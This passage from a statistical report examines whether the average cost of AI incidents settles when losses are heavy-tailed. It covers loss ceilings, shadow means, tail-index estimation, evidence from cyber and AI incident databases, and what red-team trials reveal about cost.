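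Chen and Wang report a related result for infinite-mean costs. Under some forms of positive dependence, a stronger link between the costs makes extreme totals less likely, whereas for finite-mean costs it makes them more likely. This result is a poor argument for running one model everywhere, because it assumes that each copy's cost distribution stays fixed. According to Nagaraj and Lee, the attack that makes copies fail together also makes each failure costlier, and a fleet built on one base model gains almost nothing from diversification.

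With weaker dependence, the average still goes to infinity. The capping argument needs only the average of the capped costs to converge. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem guarantees this for any process whose statistics stay the same over time and whose single long record shows every kind of behaviour in its proper proportion. *Speed Function for Biased Random Walks with Traps* (2022) notes that truncation, which works like capping, extends the theorem to infinite means. Dividing the total by something larger than n doesn't make it settle either. Auer and Liu (2026), in *Trimmed strong laws and distributional limits for exponentially mixing systems*, cite a theorem of Aaronson showing that, whatever the divisor, the ratio keeps reaching arbitrarily high values or keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero.

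Dependence between incidents can also make large costs arrive in clusters. Auer and Liu discuss an example that starts with a random number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping the whole-number part each time. The cost at each step is 1 divided by the current number. Any single cost follows the Pareto distribution with α = 1 and θ = 1, but a cost of 1,000 is followed by costs of 500, 250, 125 and so on, for a total of about 2,000. The formula for the largest incident's share of the total assumes independence, so it does not account for such clusters. Attackers who reuse an exploit until the developer patches it could produce similar clusters of AI incidents.

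Dependence causes more problems for the theory in the two-sided case. Suppose an agent repeatedly sends money to the wrong account, in amounts with an infinite mean, and recovers all of it at the next step. The running total returns to zero after every recovery, but just after a mistaken payment the average loss per step is sometimes enormous. The average therefore exceeds every level again and again but never falls below zero, which is none of the three behaviours in Kesten's theorem. Alsmeyer and Buckmann prove a version of the theorem for steps that depend on a changing background state. It requires the total change between two visits to the same state to have infinite expected size, and an infinite mean for single steps is not enough.

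Dependent Cauchy variables can even have a constant average. Chen and Wang describe a result that ten variables, each with the standard Cauchy distribution, can depend on one another so that their average is always exactly 0.5. With a different dependence, the average is always −0.5. So a perfectly steady average of two-sided outcomes may not correspond to any property of the individual outcomes.

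### Changing models and uses

The textbook theorems also assume that the distribution of costs stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee argue that it changes for AI agents because attackers adapt to defences, so past failure rates are a weak guide to future ones. The distribution can also change when developers patch models or customers give agents new permissions.

Some of this drift can make the average settle. Suppose the severity distribution stays as it is, but the developer keeps lowering the failure probability, so that at the nth use it is proportional to n^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. The number of failures in n uses then grows like n^(1−β), and the average cost per use is of order

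n^((1−β)/α − 1).

If β is greater than 1 − α, the average goes to zero, even though each use has an infinite expected cost. At α = 0.8 the threshold is β = 0.2, so the failure probability must fall by more than about 37% with each tenfold increase in uses. A developer who patches faults as users report them might well achieve that.

Drift in the other direction, from a finite mean to an infinite one, is harder to notice. Suppose an agent has only done tasks where the harm from failures has a tail index of 2, and its average harm per use has settled. Customers then start using it for a new kind of task, where the harm from failures has a tail index of 0.8. Even if only one use in a thousand is of the new kind, the expected harm per use is now infinite, because the heaviest tail in a mixture determines whether the mean is finite. The first 100,000 uses after the change would include about 100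 of the new tasks. If each has a 0.8% chance of failing, there is a 45% chance that none of them would fail.

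## Does a ceiling on harm, or a mean that is just finite, make the average usable?

Wealth and the number of people are finite, so there is a ceiling on the loss any AI incident can cause, and a cost with a ceiling has a finite mean. The law of large numbers then applies, and the average settles as incidents accumulate. For this reason, Grassi and Coluccia (2021), in *On the Sum of Random Samples with Bounded Pareto Distribution*, call infinite means physically implausible. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give the example of a bank worth $10 billion. An infinite-mean model allows a single loss of $15 billion, but for the bank this is no different from losing $10 billion, since either loss ruins it.

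When the mean is finite, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average eventually settles, but it doesn't give the number of incidents needed. Suppose that in the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8) any loss above $1 trillion counts as exactly $1 trillion. Only about one incident in 16 million reaches that ceiling. A set of 10,000 incidents therefore has a 99.94% chance of containing no loss that the ceiling would change, in which case the average is the same as it would be without a ceiling. For a million incidents, the chance is still 94%.

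The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot applied this kind of reasoning to variance when he studied cotton prices in *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963). The average squared price change did not seem to approach any limit, even though his sample was enormous by economic standards. He proposed treating the largest observed daily changes as if they were infinitely large. In *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, Fama (1963) summarized the hypothesis as the claim that the variances "behave as if they were infinite".

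Chen and Wang extend the defence to the mean. They accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit real losses better. They also cite Mandelbrot, who later replied to critics that sample averages can keep growing as data accumulate, even if a bound exists in principle. They add that one can always impose a bound on the model, but the results may then depend on the bound or be misleading.

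### The capped mean

The capped mean, familiar from the argument that the Pareto average grows without limit, is the area under the exceedance curve up to the ceiling M. For a Pareto cost with α below 1,

E[min(X, M)] = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx (from θ to M) = (θ^α M^(1−α) − αθ) / (1 − α).

When M is large, the capped mean grows in proportion to M^(1−α). At α = 0.8, a ceiling ten times higher raises the mean by nearly 60%. In the running example, raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the mean from about $311,000 to about $788,000. A ceiling makes the mean finite, but calculating its value requires choosing a specific ceiling first.

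Most of this mean comes from losses that a developer is unlikely to see. The largest of 10,000 incidents is typically on the order of $100 million, and a ceiling at that level would give a capped mean of only $46,000. With the ceiling at $1 trillion, about 85% of the mean therefore comes from the parts of losses above $100 million. Across samples of 10,000 incidents, the median sample average is $55,000, less than a fifth of the true mean. If one of the 10,000 incidents did reach the $1 trillion ceiling, the sample average would be at least $100 million, more than 300 times the true mean.

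A capped cost has a finite variance, so the usual margin of error is valid for a large enough sample. For a high ceiling, the number of incidents needed to bring the standard error down to a fraction r of the mean is about

n ≈ (1/r²) × (2(1 − α)² / (2 − α)) × (M/θ)^α.

The last factor, (M/θ)^α, is the average number of incidents for each one that reaches the ceiling. At α = 0.8 and r = 10%, the other factors multiply to about 7, so the developer needs enough incidents to expect about seven at the ceiling. With a $1 trillion ceiling, that is about 110 million incidents. An agent that fails in 0.8% of uses would need roughly 14 billion uses to produce them.

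*Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2015) proposes a formal test for a ceiling, and *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a test whose null hypothesis is an unbounded Pareto distribution. Such tests can work when the largest observed losses fall short of what a Pareto tail would produce, but they cannot find a ceiling far above the data. A $1 trillion ceiling would affect only 0.06% of samples of 10,000 incidents, so the detection rate of any test on such a sample could exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 0.06 percentage points.

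### A mean that is just finite

If α is slightly above 1, the mean is finite even without a ceiling, but the sample average approaches it very slowly. With θ = $1,000 and α = 1.1, the mean is $11,000 and the error of the sample average shrinks like n^(−1/11). Halving the error takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much data, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite.

The error is also lopsided because most samples miss the rare, very large losses that supply much of the mean. Their averages are too low, while a few samples have averages that are far too high. Correspondingly, Mandelbrot noted that if a stable law with a heavier right tail has a finite mean, that mean is above the median. The table gives approximate medians for α = 1.1, calculated from the stable limit.

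| Incidents observed | Median average cost | Shortfall from the true mean of $11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,900 | 55% |
| 10,000 | $7,000 | 36% |
| 1 million | $8,400 | 24% |
| 100 million | $9,300 | 16% |

The median average would not come within 10% of the mean until there had been roughly 15 billion incidents.

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compares how many observations different distributions need for an equally stable average. Matching 30 observations from a normal distribution takes 543 from a Pareto distribution with α = 3, even though its variance is finite. At α ≈ 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, it takes more than a billion times as many observations as the normal. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) reports that samples also tend to underestimate the share of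 a total that comes from its largest 1% of observations. In simulations with a heavy tail, the median estimate was 37% for samples of 1,000 and 59% for samples of 100 million, and it was still rising.

The exact ceiling matters much less at α = 1.1 than at α = 0.8. Raising it from $1 billion to $100 trillion increases the capped mean only from about $8,500 to $10,200. A developer who knew that α was 1.1 could therefore use the formula to estimate the mean fairly well, even while the average of observed costs was still far off. How precisely α can be estimated from real data is an empirical question.

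### Cirillo and Taleb's transformation

Cirillo and Taleb devised a way to calculate the mean of losses that appear to have an infinite mean but have a ceiling. They call such losses "apparently infinite-mean" phenomena. Let Y be a loss between a lower bound L and a known ceiling H. The method has four steps.

1. Replace each loss Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). For losses far below the ceiling, Z is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so Z has no ceiling.
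2. Choose a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z above it. A theorem of extreme value theory justifies this choice, because for a wide class of distributions the tail above a high enough threshold is close to a generalised Pareto. The fit gives a scale and an estimate of 1/α.
3. Convert the fitted distribution back into losses with the inverse formula, Y = H − (H − L) × exp(−(Z − L)/H).
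4. Calculate the mean of the resulting distribution, which is finite because no value of Y exceeds H. Cirillo and Taleb call it the shadow mean, since it is not directly visible in the data.

If the lower bound is $1,000 and the ceiling is $1 trillion, a loss of $1 million changes by about 50 cents in the first step. A loss of $500 billion becomes about $693 billion, and one of $999 billion becomes about $6.9 trillion. The transformation therefore hardly changes any loss that a developer is likely to have observed. When the tail is an exact Pareto with minimum θ, the shadow mean is

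θ + (H − θ) × e^(θ/H) × (θ/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, θ/H),

where Γ(·, ·) is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral that most statistical software can evaluate. For the running example with a $1 trillion ceiling, this gives about $286,000.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to an earlier study of 47,000 operational losses at 89 banks. They didn't have the loss data, so they used the study's fitted parameters and assumed a ceiling of 100 billion. The study had found an infinite mean for trading and sales, so it described the worst 1% of losses by their median. With the ceiling, Cirillo and Taleb could calculate a mean for the same losses, and it was almost nine times the median. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) takes the world's population as the ceiling on war deaths. Its shadow mean is almost three times the sample mean when the threshold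 for including a war is low.

Their test on artificial data looks very successful. They drew 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 and a minimum of 100, truncated at 100 million. The true mean was 5,940, the sample average was 3,516, and the shadow mean was 5,922.

But that last figure is close partly by luck. With the true parameters, the shadow-mean formula gives about 6,900, which is 16% too high. In this sample the estimated tail index was 0.82 instead of 0.8, and this error happened to cancel the formula's error. Cirillo and Taleb report an estimate of 1.22 for 1/α, with a standard error of 0.07. Moving that estimate by one standard error in either direction, with the other inputs fixed, changes the shadow mean to about 3,900 or 8,500. The method also used the true ceiling, which no one could have learned from the data.

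Cirillo and Taleb argue that their results do not depend much on the ceiling H as long as its order of magnitude is right. In the bank data, halving H lowered the mean of the worst 1% of corporate-finance losses by only 13%. That is reassuring for a bank, whose value is known to within a factor of two, but two reasonable people might choose ceilings for an AI system that differ by a factor of 10,000.

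### One ceiling, several means

Even a known ceiling doesn't determine the mean, which also depends on how the tail behaves just below the ceiling. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) compares its transformation with two simpler treatments, capping and truncation. Truncation rules out losses above the ceiling and spreads their probability over the losses below it. For the running example with a $1 trillion ceiling, the mean is about $248,000 with truncation, $286,000 with the transformation and $311,000 with capping.

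Taleb and Cirillo present their transformation as a smooth alternative to truncation and expect truncation to give a higher mean. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, finds that truncation gives a lower mean, because the transformation takes all the probability that an unbounded power law would put above H and moves it below H. Every value of Z above H becomes a loss of at least 63% of H, and the probability density goes to infinity at H. Corral calls this unphysical. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to epidemics, where it gives extra weight to diseases that kill almost everyone on Earth.

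Corral took the tail index of 0.62 from that study of 72 epidemics, set the ceiling at 8 billion deaths, and calculated the mean death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people.

| Treatment of the tail | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential damping on a scale of 4 billion deaths | 12.5 million |
| Truncation at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
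| Capping at 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

The last three treatments differ noticeably only for epidemics with more than about a billion deaths. Corral calculates that a set of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing one that large. For the exponentially damped tail, the chance of seeing an epidemic in the range where it differs from the others is about 5%. We therefore cannot determine from the historical record which of these means is right. Corral concludes that calculating a mean from such data is pointless, since the result mostly reflects the choice of model.

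Corral also doubts that the world's population is the right ceiling. Most epidemics die out long before they reach everyone, so the practical limit may be far lower. If the damping sets in on a scale of 80 million deaths instead of 4 billion, the mean falls to 2.7 million. Many AI agents probably also have a practical limit far below the largest conceivable loss. An agent that can issue refunds from one company's account will hit the limits of that account long before it threatens the world economy. Evidence about what an agent can access may therefore help set a ceiling more than a larger sample of its failures would.

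### Whose ceiling?

The ceiling also depends on whose losses we count. Beirlant and colleagues give the maximum possible loss in an insurance treaty as one natural bound. Taleb and Cirillo list others, including a firm's market value for its own losses, the size of the planet for environmental harm and the world's population for wars. The table applies four ceilings to the running example. The figures are illustrative and assume that one power law holds all the way up to each ceiling, which is doubtful for any real agent.

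| Whose loss | Ceiling | Capped mean per incident | Incidents for each one that reaches the ceiling | Incidents needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer, up to its policy limit | $1 million | $15,900 | 250 | 2,500 |
| A company, up to its total assets | $10 billion | $122,000 | 400,000 | 2.8 million |
| The world, up to about a year's output | $100 trillion | $788,000 | 630 million | 4.2 billion |
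| Everyone alive, at $10 million per life | $80 quadrillion | $3.0 million | 130 billion | 890 billion |

For the insurer, the ceiling does make the average usable after about 2,500 incidents, provided that they are independent and the agent does not change. A contract enforces the ceiling, so nobody has to guess it. Insurers routinely split a large loss into layers at such amounts, with different parties covering different layers.

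However, an insurer's total loss from a shared flaw can far exceed the limit on any one policy. Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, which raises the most it can lose at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies capped at $1 million each, all covering agents built on one model, could lose $10 billion to a single flaw in that model.

Someone else bears any harm above a policy limit or a company's assets. Cirillo and Taleb say that their ceiling covers the bank's own losses, not further losses that may spread through the financial system. If the right ceiling for society is $100 trillion, about 85% of the expected harm per incident in the table lies above the company's $10 billion. A developer that capped losses at its own assets would get the right figure for its shareholders but seriously underestimate the harm to everyone else.

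Annual world output is not a strict ceiling on cost, because an incident that did lasting damage could exceed it. Human extinction is a definite limit on the number of deaths, but turning it into dollars requires a price per life and a decision about whether to count people who would otherwise have been born later. The table leaves out those future people. Cirillo and Taleb cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who used climate change to argue that standard economic analysis breaks down when the tail is this heavy. Averaging also breaks down when the ceiling is extinction, because the estimate becomes reliable only after several incidents have reached the ceiling, and extinction can happen only once.

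## How heavy is the tail of AI losses, as far as the records show?

The tail index α determines whether the average AI loss settles, and how soon. Researchers can estimate α only from recorded losses, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for monetary losses from AI. The closest evidence comes from estimates for other kinds of loss, such as those from bank errors and cyberattacks, which fall on both sides of 1.

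### Estimating a tail index

The most common method is the Hill estimator. If losses above a threshold u follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The method therefore takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next loss in the ranking (number k + 1), averages the logarithms and inverts the result:

α̂ = k / (ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)),

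where X₁ is the largest loss, X₂ the second largest, and so on. This works even when the mean is infinite, because logarithms shrink the influence of the largest losses. With a threshold of $1 million, a $10 billion loss counts four times as much as a $10 million loss, instead of a thousand times as much.

The standard error of the estimate is about α̂/√k, where k is the number of large losses. If a developer has 25 large losses and estimates α at 0.9, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% range runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.25. If α were 1.25, the mean of losses above the threshold would be five times the threshold. If α were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite. Twenty-five losses are too few to tell which is true. The developer would need more than 300 before the 95% range around an estimate of 0.9 could exclude 1.

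The estimate also depends on k. If k is too large, ordinary losses distort the result, and if it is too small, the result is imprecise. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a stretch where it hardly changes. Chen and Wang show such a stretch for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where α stays at about 0.85 when k is near the largest 5% of costs. They also mention stock data with no such stretch. The range of 0.55 to 1.25 does not include the error from choosing k.

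The main alternative is the generalised Pareto fit, which Cirillo and Taleb's method also uses. It describes the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and ξ equals 1/α when the tail is a power law. The Hill estimator assumes a power law, but this fit also allows an exponential tail (ξ = 0) or an upper limit on losses (ξ < 0). That flexibility makes the estimate less precise. If a fit to 25 losses gave the same α estimate of 0.9, the usual large-sample formula would put the 95% range for α at about 0.5 to 3.5.

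To check such a fit, analysts often draw a mean-excess plot, which shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which losses above u exceed it. If the distribution is generalised Pareto with a finite mean, the points should lie near a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). When ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, but a plot of real data still shows finite values. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) proves that in this case the plot approaches a random curve, whose height depends on the few largest losses however large the sample is.

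An analyst could easily miss the problem, because the plot cannot indicate an infinite mean. Analysts usually estimate ξ from the slope b as b/(1 + b), which is below 1 for every positive b and so implies a finite mean. Plotting the logarithms of the largest losses against the values expected from an exponential distribution avoids this. Ghosh and Resnick note that this plot approaches a line with slope ξ whether or not the mean is finite.

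### Bank losses, nuclear accidents and IT projects

Chen and Wang collect tail indices from many fields. Moscadelli (2004) estimated them for the bank data that Cirillo and Taleb later reworked. Eling and Wirfs (2019) studied cyber losses, Hofert and Wüthrich (2012) nuclear power accidents, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) cost overruns in information technology projects. The table gives these results and a few others from Chen and Wang's review.

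| Type of loss | Estimated tail index α |
|---|---|
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cost overruns in IT projects | can be 1 or less |
| Fraud detected in companies | 0.65 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Most major damage lines in a Swiss solvency test | 1 to 2 (default values) |

Six of Moscadelli's eight business lines have estimates below 1, but only two are significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The other four could still have a finite mean. Chen and Wang also chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so the list is not a fair sample of all losses. They note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean.

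It is unclear how far these figures apply to AI. An agent that moves money for a bank can make many of the mistakes a clerk can, which is a reason to take the bank data seriously. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that agents differ from both employees and ordinary software. Attackers can hijack them with plain language, and developers can change the behaviour of every copy at once.

### Conflicting evidence from cyber losses

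Cyber losses are probably the closest well-documented analogue to AI losses, but studies disagree about how heavy their tail is. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds Hill estimates below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020 and concludes that cyber losses mostly have an infinite mean, whatever the business sector or type of risk.

Other studies favour the log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) compares the log-normal, Pareto and Weibull distributions on three sets of cyber losses, and the log-normal fits all three sets best. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a log-normal to losses from 2008 to 2020, the same years as the Hill study. The median is $108,000 and the mean is $16.8 million.

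These results conflict less than they seem to, because a Hill estimate below 1 does not rule out a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean. The quantiles of the last distribution, a log-normal, imply that the logarithms of the losses have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Applying the Hill estimator to the largest 5% of losses from that distribution would give an estimate of about 0.75. The estimate would rise above 1 only if an analyst used less than about the largest 0.5%.

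A good log-normal fit does not rule out an infinite mean either. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* compares distributions by how well they fit all the losses, most of which are outside the tail, so a distribution can score best by describing ordinary losses well. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* itself mentions regression results in which the mean may be infinite for some risk types and companies.

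Even if the log-normal is right, averaging recorded losses would be of little practical use. More than half of the $16.8 million mean comes from the one loss in a thousand that exceeds $2 billion. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% of its value would require about 2.5 million independent incidents.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used newer data but could not separate the two possibilities. They had a language model sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 cyber events that each hit at least two organisations. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. Their fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74. Under this fit, multiplying the minimum event size by ten makes events about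 5.5 times rarer.

The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test. Two distributions with finite means, a log-normal and a power law with an exponential cut-off, fitted slightly better, but the differences were not significant.

The tail index for money can also differ from the tail index for victims. If losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, α is 0.74 for both. But Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If an event's total loss grew in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power 0.7, the tail index for money would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean loss would be finite.

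Extrapolating from this fit is also risky. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, with losses of perhaps $200 billion, should occur about once every 206 years. When they resampled the data, the standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years. They predict an event ten times larger than the largest once every 28 years, but on one reading of the historical record, there were nine between 1998 and 2026. They reply that most historical losses date from before 2005, and that a higher estimate of the cost of recent events leaves only one such event since then.

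### AI incident databases

Most public records of AI incidents do not give losses in money. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted reports. It rates severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the June 2026 version, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and ten received the top score of 5.

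These scores are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring how far apart they are. Giudici and colleagues therefore avoid treating them as amounts. A tail index depends on how many times larger one loss is than another, so nobody can calculate a tail index for monetary losses from these scores.

Converting the scores into dollars doesn't work either. The research group MIT FutureTech gives dollar bands for a closely related five-level scale, with financial losses below $10,000 at level 1 and losses of $100 billion or more at level 5. If the tracker's scores had the same meaning, ten AI incidents would each have cost at least $100 billion, and α would be no higher than about 0.22. The costliest cyber event between 2020 and 2024 in Henderson and colleagues' sources cost $1.7 billion, so the tracker's top scores evidently don't correspond to losses as large as the dollar bands imply.

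Raters also disagree about severity. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two experts each rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, which is a low standard. The same report warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which could badly distort the count of top scores. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites similar disagreement among the human curators of the AI Incident Database.

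Without loss data, people who model AI insurance have to borrow from neighbouring fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this for its range of severities, which runs from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar payment-system failures. It does not estimate how often real AI agents cause claims.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

There is some evidence on how often AI incidents occur relative to use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compares two indices for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series:

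- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's published figures on content moderation and child-safety reports;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-safety reports;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI.

The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight. The company scales each series to its 2023 value where one exists. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

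The company tested this result by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and the exception was partly due to missing data for 2023. With any one series removed, the fall was between 69% and 89%. But in the only comparison within a single provider, OpenAI, the ratio fell by only about 12% between 2024 and 2025, as moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold.

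The company acknowledges several weaknesses in the index. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident series mix actual harm, misuse that a provider stopped and unproven allegations in court. The usage series mostly describe consumers, whereas the paper is mainly about businesses, which have reasons to keep AI failures quiet. The company also states that the ratio does not show how losses are distributed. A fivefold increase in average severity would cancel an 80% fall in incident frequency.

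For severity, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* relies on examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false AI-generated claims, saying they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which the paper says could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. It describes these cases as signs of a thickening tail.

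They could also result from more incidents. If the number of incidents doubles each year, more than half of a three-year total occurs in the final year, so the largest loss will probably occur that year too, even if the severity distribution has not changed. In the running example, where α is 0.8, 3.8 times as many incidents make the typical largest loss about five times larger. To show that the tail itself is thickening, one would have to compare the distribution of losses in different years.

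### Expert estimates of severity

MIT FutureTech has asked experts to judge severity directly. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. In the business-as-usual scenario, they assumed that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks.

The answers are useful for comparing risks, but they describe the harm from a whole category of risk over five years, not the cost of one incident. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of losses above $100 million and a 10% chance of losses above $100 billion. A power law through these two points would have α = 0.1. But the expert may just think there is a 10% chance of a global disaster, which is little evidence of how severity varies from one incident to the next.

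The top level is also very broad, covering financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion and physical harm from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence. Experts had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm, so a rating of 5 could refer to deaths, money or the collapse of democracy.

### Why the tail might be heavy

One hypothesis is that shared model providers cause heavy tails. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A shared defect can make the total loss very large, but it does not by itself produce a power law. If every defect hit all customers equally, the total would be large each time without varying much. A heavy tail requires either the number of affected customers or the damage to each one to vary enormously from one defect to the next.

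Chen and Wang report that company size follows a power law with α close to 1. If an agent's worst mistakes cost an amount roughly proportional to the size of the company that uses it, the losses would have about the same tail index. Such proportionality is plausible for an agent with access to a company's main database or accounts, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI losses.

Another hypothesis involves thresholds. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a random feature c of an AI system, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it. Losses are zero while c is below a critical value c\*, and they jump when c crosses it. Suppose that just above the threshold the loss is K/(c − c\*)^q, where K and q are positive constants. The loss then exceeds a large x only if c is within (K/x)^(1/q) above the threshold, so

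P(loss > x) ≈ f(c\*) × (K/x)^(1/q),

where f(c\*) is the probability density of c at the threshold. This is a power law with α = 1/q, and its mean is infinite if q is 1 or more. The mathematics is the same as for a ratio whose denominator can come close to zero.

The argument depends on losses being largest just past the threshold. In Perrier's main example, a fold, the jump instead grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold. Very large losses then require c to go far beyond c\*, so the loss has a power-law tail only if c has one. If c were normally distributed, the mean loss would be finite whenever the loss grows as a power of the jump. Perrier calls the model a toy model, uses no loss data and leaves open what c would be in a real AI system.

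Some mechanisms would make the tail lighter. Henderson and colleagues point out that during the NotPetya cyberattack, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before the infection could reach them. AI developers may be able to limit losses similarly by withdrawing a faulty model, if they notice the fault in time.

### Missing and unfinished records

Gaps in the records can bias the tail index in either direction. If every large loss had the same chance of entering a database, the missing ones would not bias it. But journalists and volunteers probably notice larger losses more often. If the chance of a report grows like x^0.3 over the relevant range, where x is the size of the loss, the tail index of recorded losses is 0.3 lower than that of all losses. A true index of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would then look like 0.9, which implies an infinite one.

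Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a confidential settlement can hide a very large loss. In the example with 25 losses and an estimate of 0.9, the largest loss would typically be about 70 times the threshold. Without it, the estimate from the other 24 would be about 1.02, and the mean would appear finite. Insurance records also understate losses above the policy limit, because the insurer pays only up to that limit. This is one reason Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of dollars.

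Mistakes in the largest amounts matter for the same reason. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which uses complaints to the French gendarmerie, reports manual checks of the amounts above €40,000 (about the largest 1.8%). AI incident databases have no comparable set of amounts to check. They also combine technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles, which makes trends hard to see, as MIT researcher Simon Mylius told TIME.

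The AI records are also short and unfinished. The incident-to-usage comparison covers three years and counts lawsuits when plaintiffs file them, often long before anyone knows what they will cost. More years of data will help only if models and their uses do not change too much. Even if all 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data had accurate dollar amounts, the largest 5% would be only 75 losses. If those losses gave a tail-index estimate of 0.9, the 95% range would run from about 0.70 to 1.10, so the mean could still be either finite or infinite.

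## What can a finite set of red-team trials say about cost?

Existing loss records are too sparse to determine the tail index of AI losses, but a developer can produce new data by running red-team trials. These trials show how often a model misbehaves, but rarely what the misbehaviour would have cost.

### What a trial records

A red-team trial is usually graded pass or fail, or scored on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. The average of such bounded results always converges, but to a failure rate or mean score rather than a cost.

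The failure rate depends on what the grader counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) applies eight graders from earlier red-teaming studies to the same 2,080 model responses. Some graders count any response that is not a refusal, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. The broader definition produces more failures, many of them harmless. A developer who multiplies the failure rate from the broader definition by the average cost of serious incidents will overestimate the expected harm.

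Trials rarely reveal costs because testers set them up so that no real harm occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. Testers therefore use simulated customers and accounts. These trials sometimes suggest a cost, as when an agent wrongly refunds $500 to a fake customer. But if the fake account holds $10,000, no trial can record a larger loss, and none includes the lawsuits that might follow a real incident.

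Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the expected loss from failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm].

Ordinary red-team trials estimate the probability of failure. To estimate the probability that a failure leads to harm, testers have to force failures and see how often safeguards such as spending limits and human approval prevent the harm. Estimating the severity of the harm requires evidence about real consequences. Running more ordinary trials makes only the first estimate more precise.

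### When no trial fails

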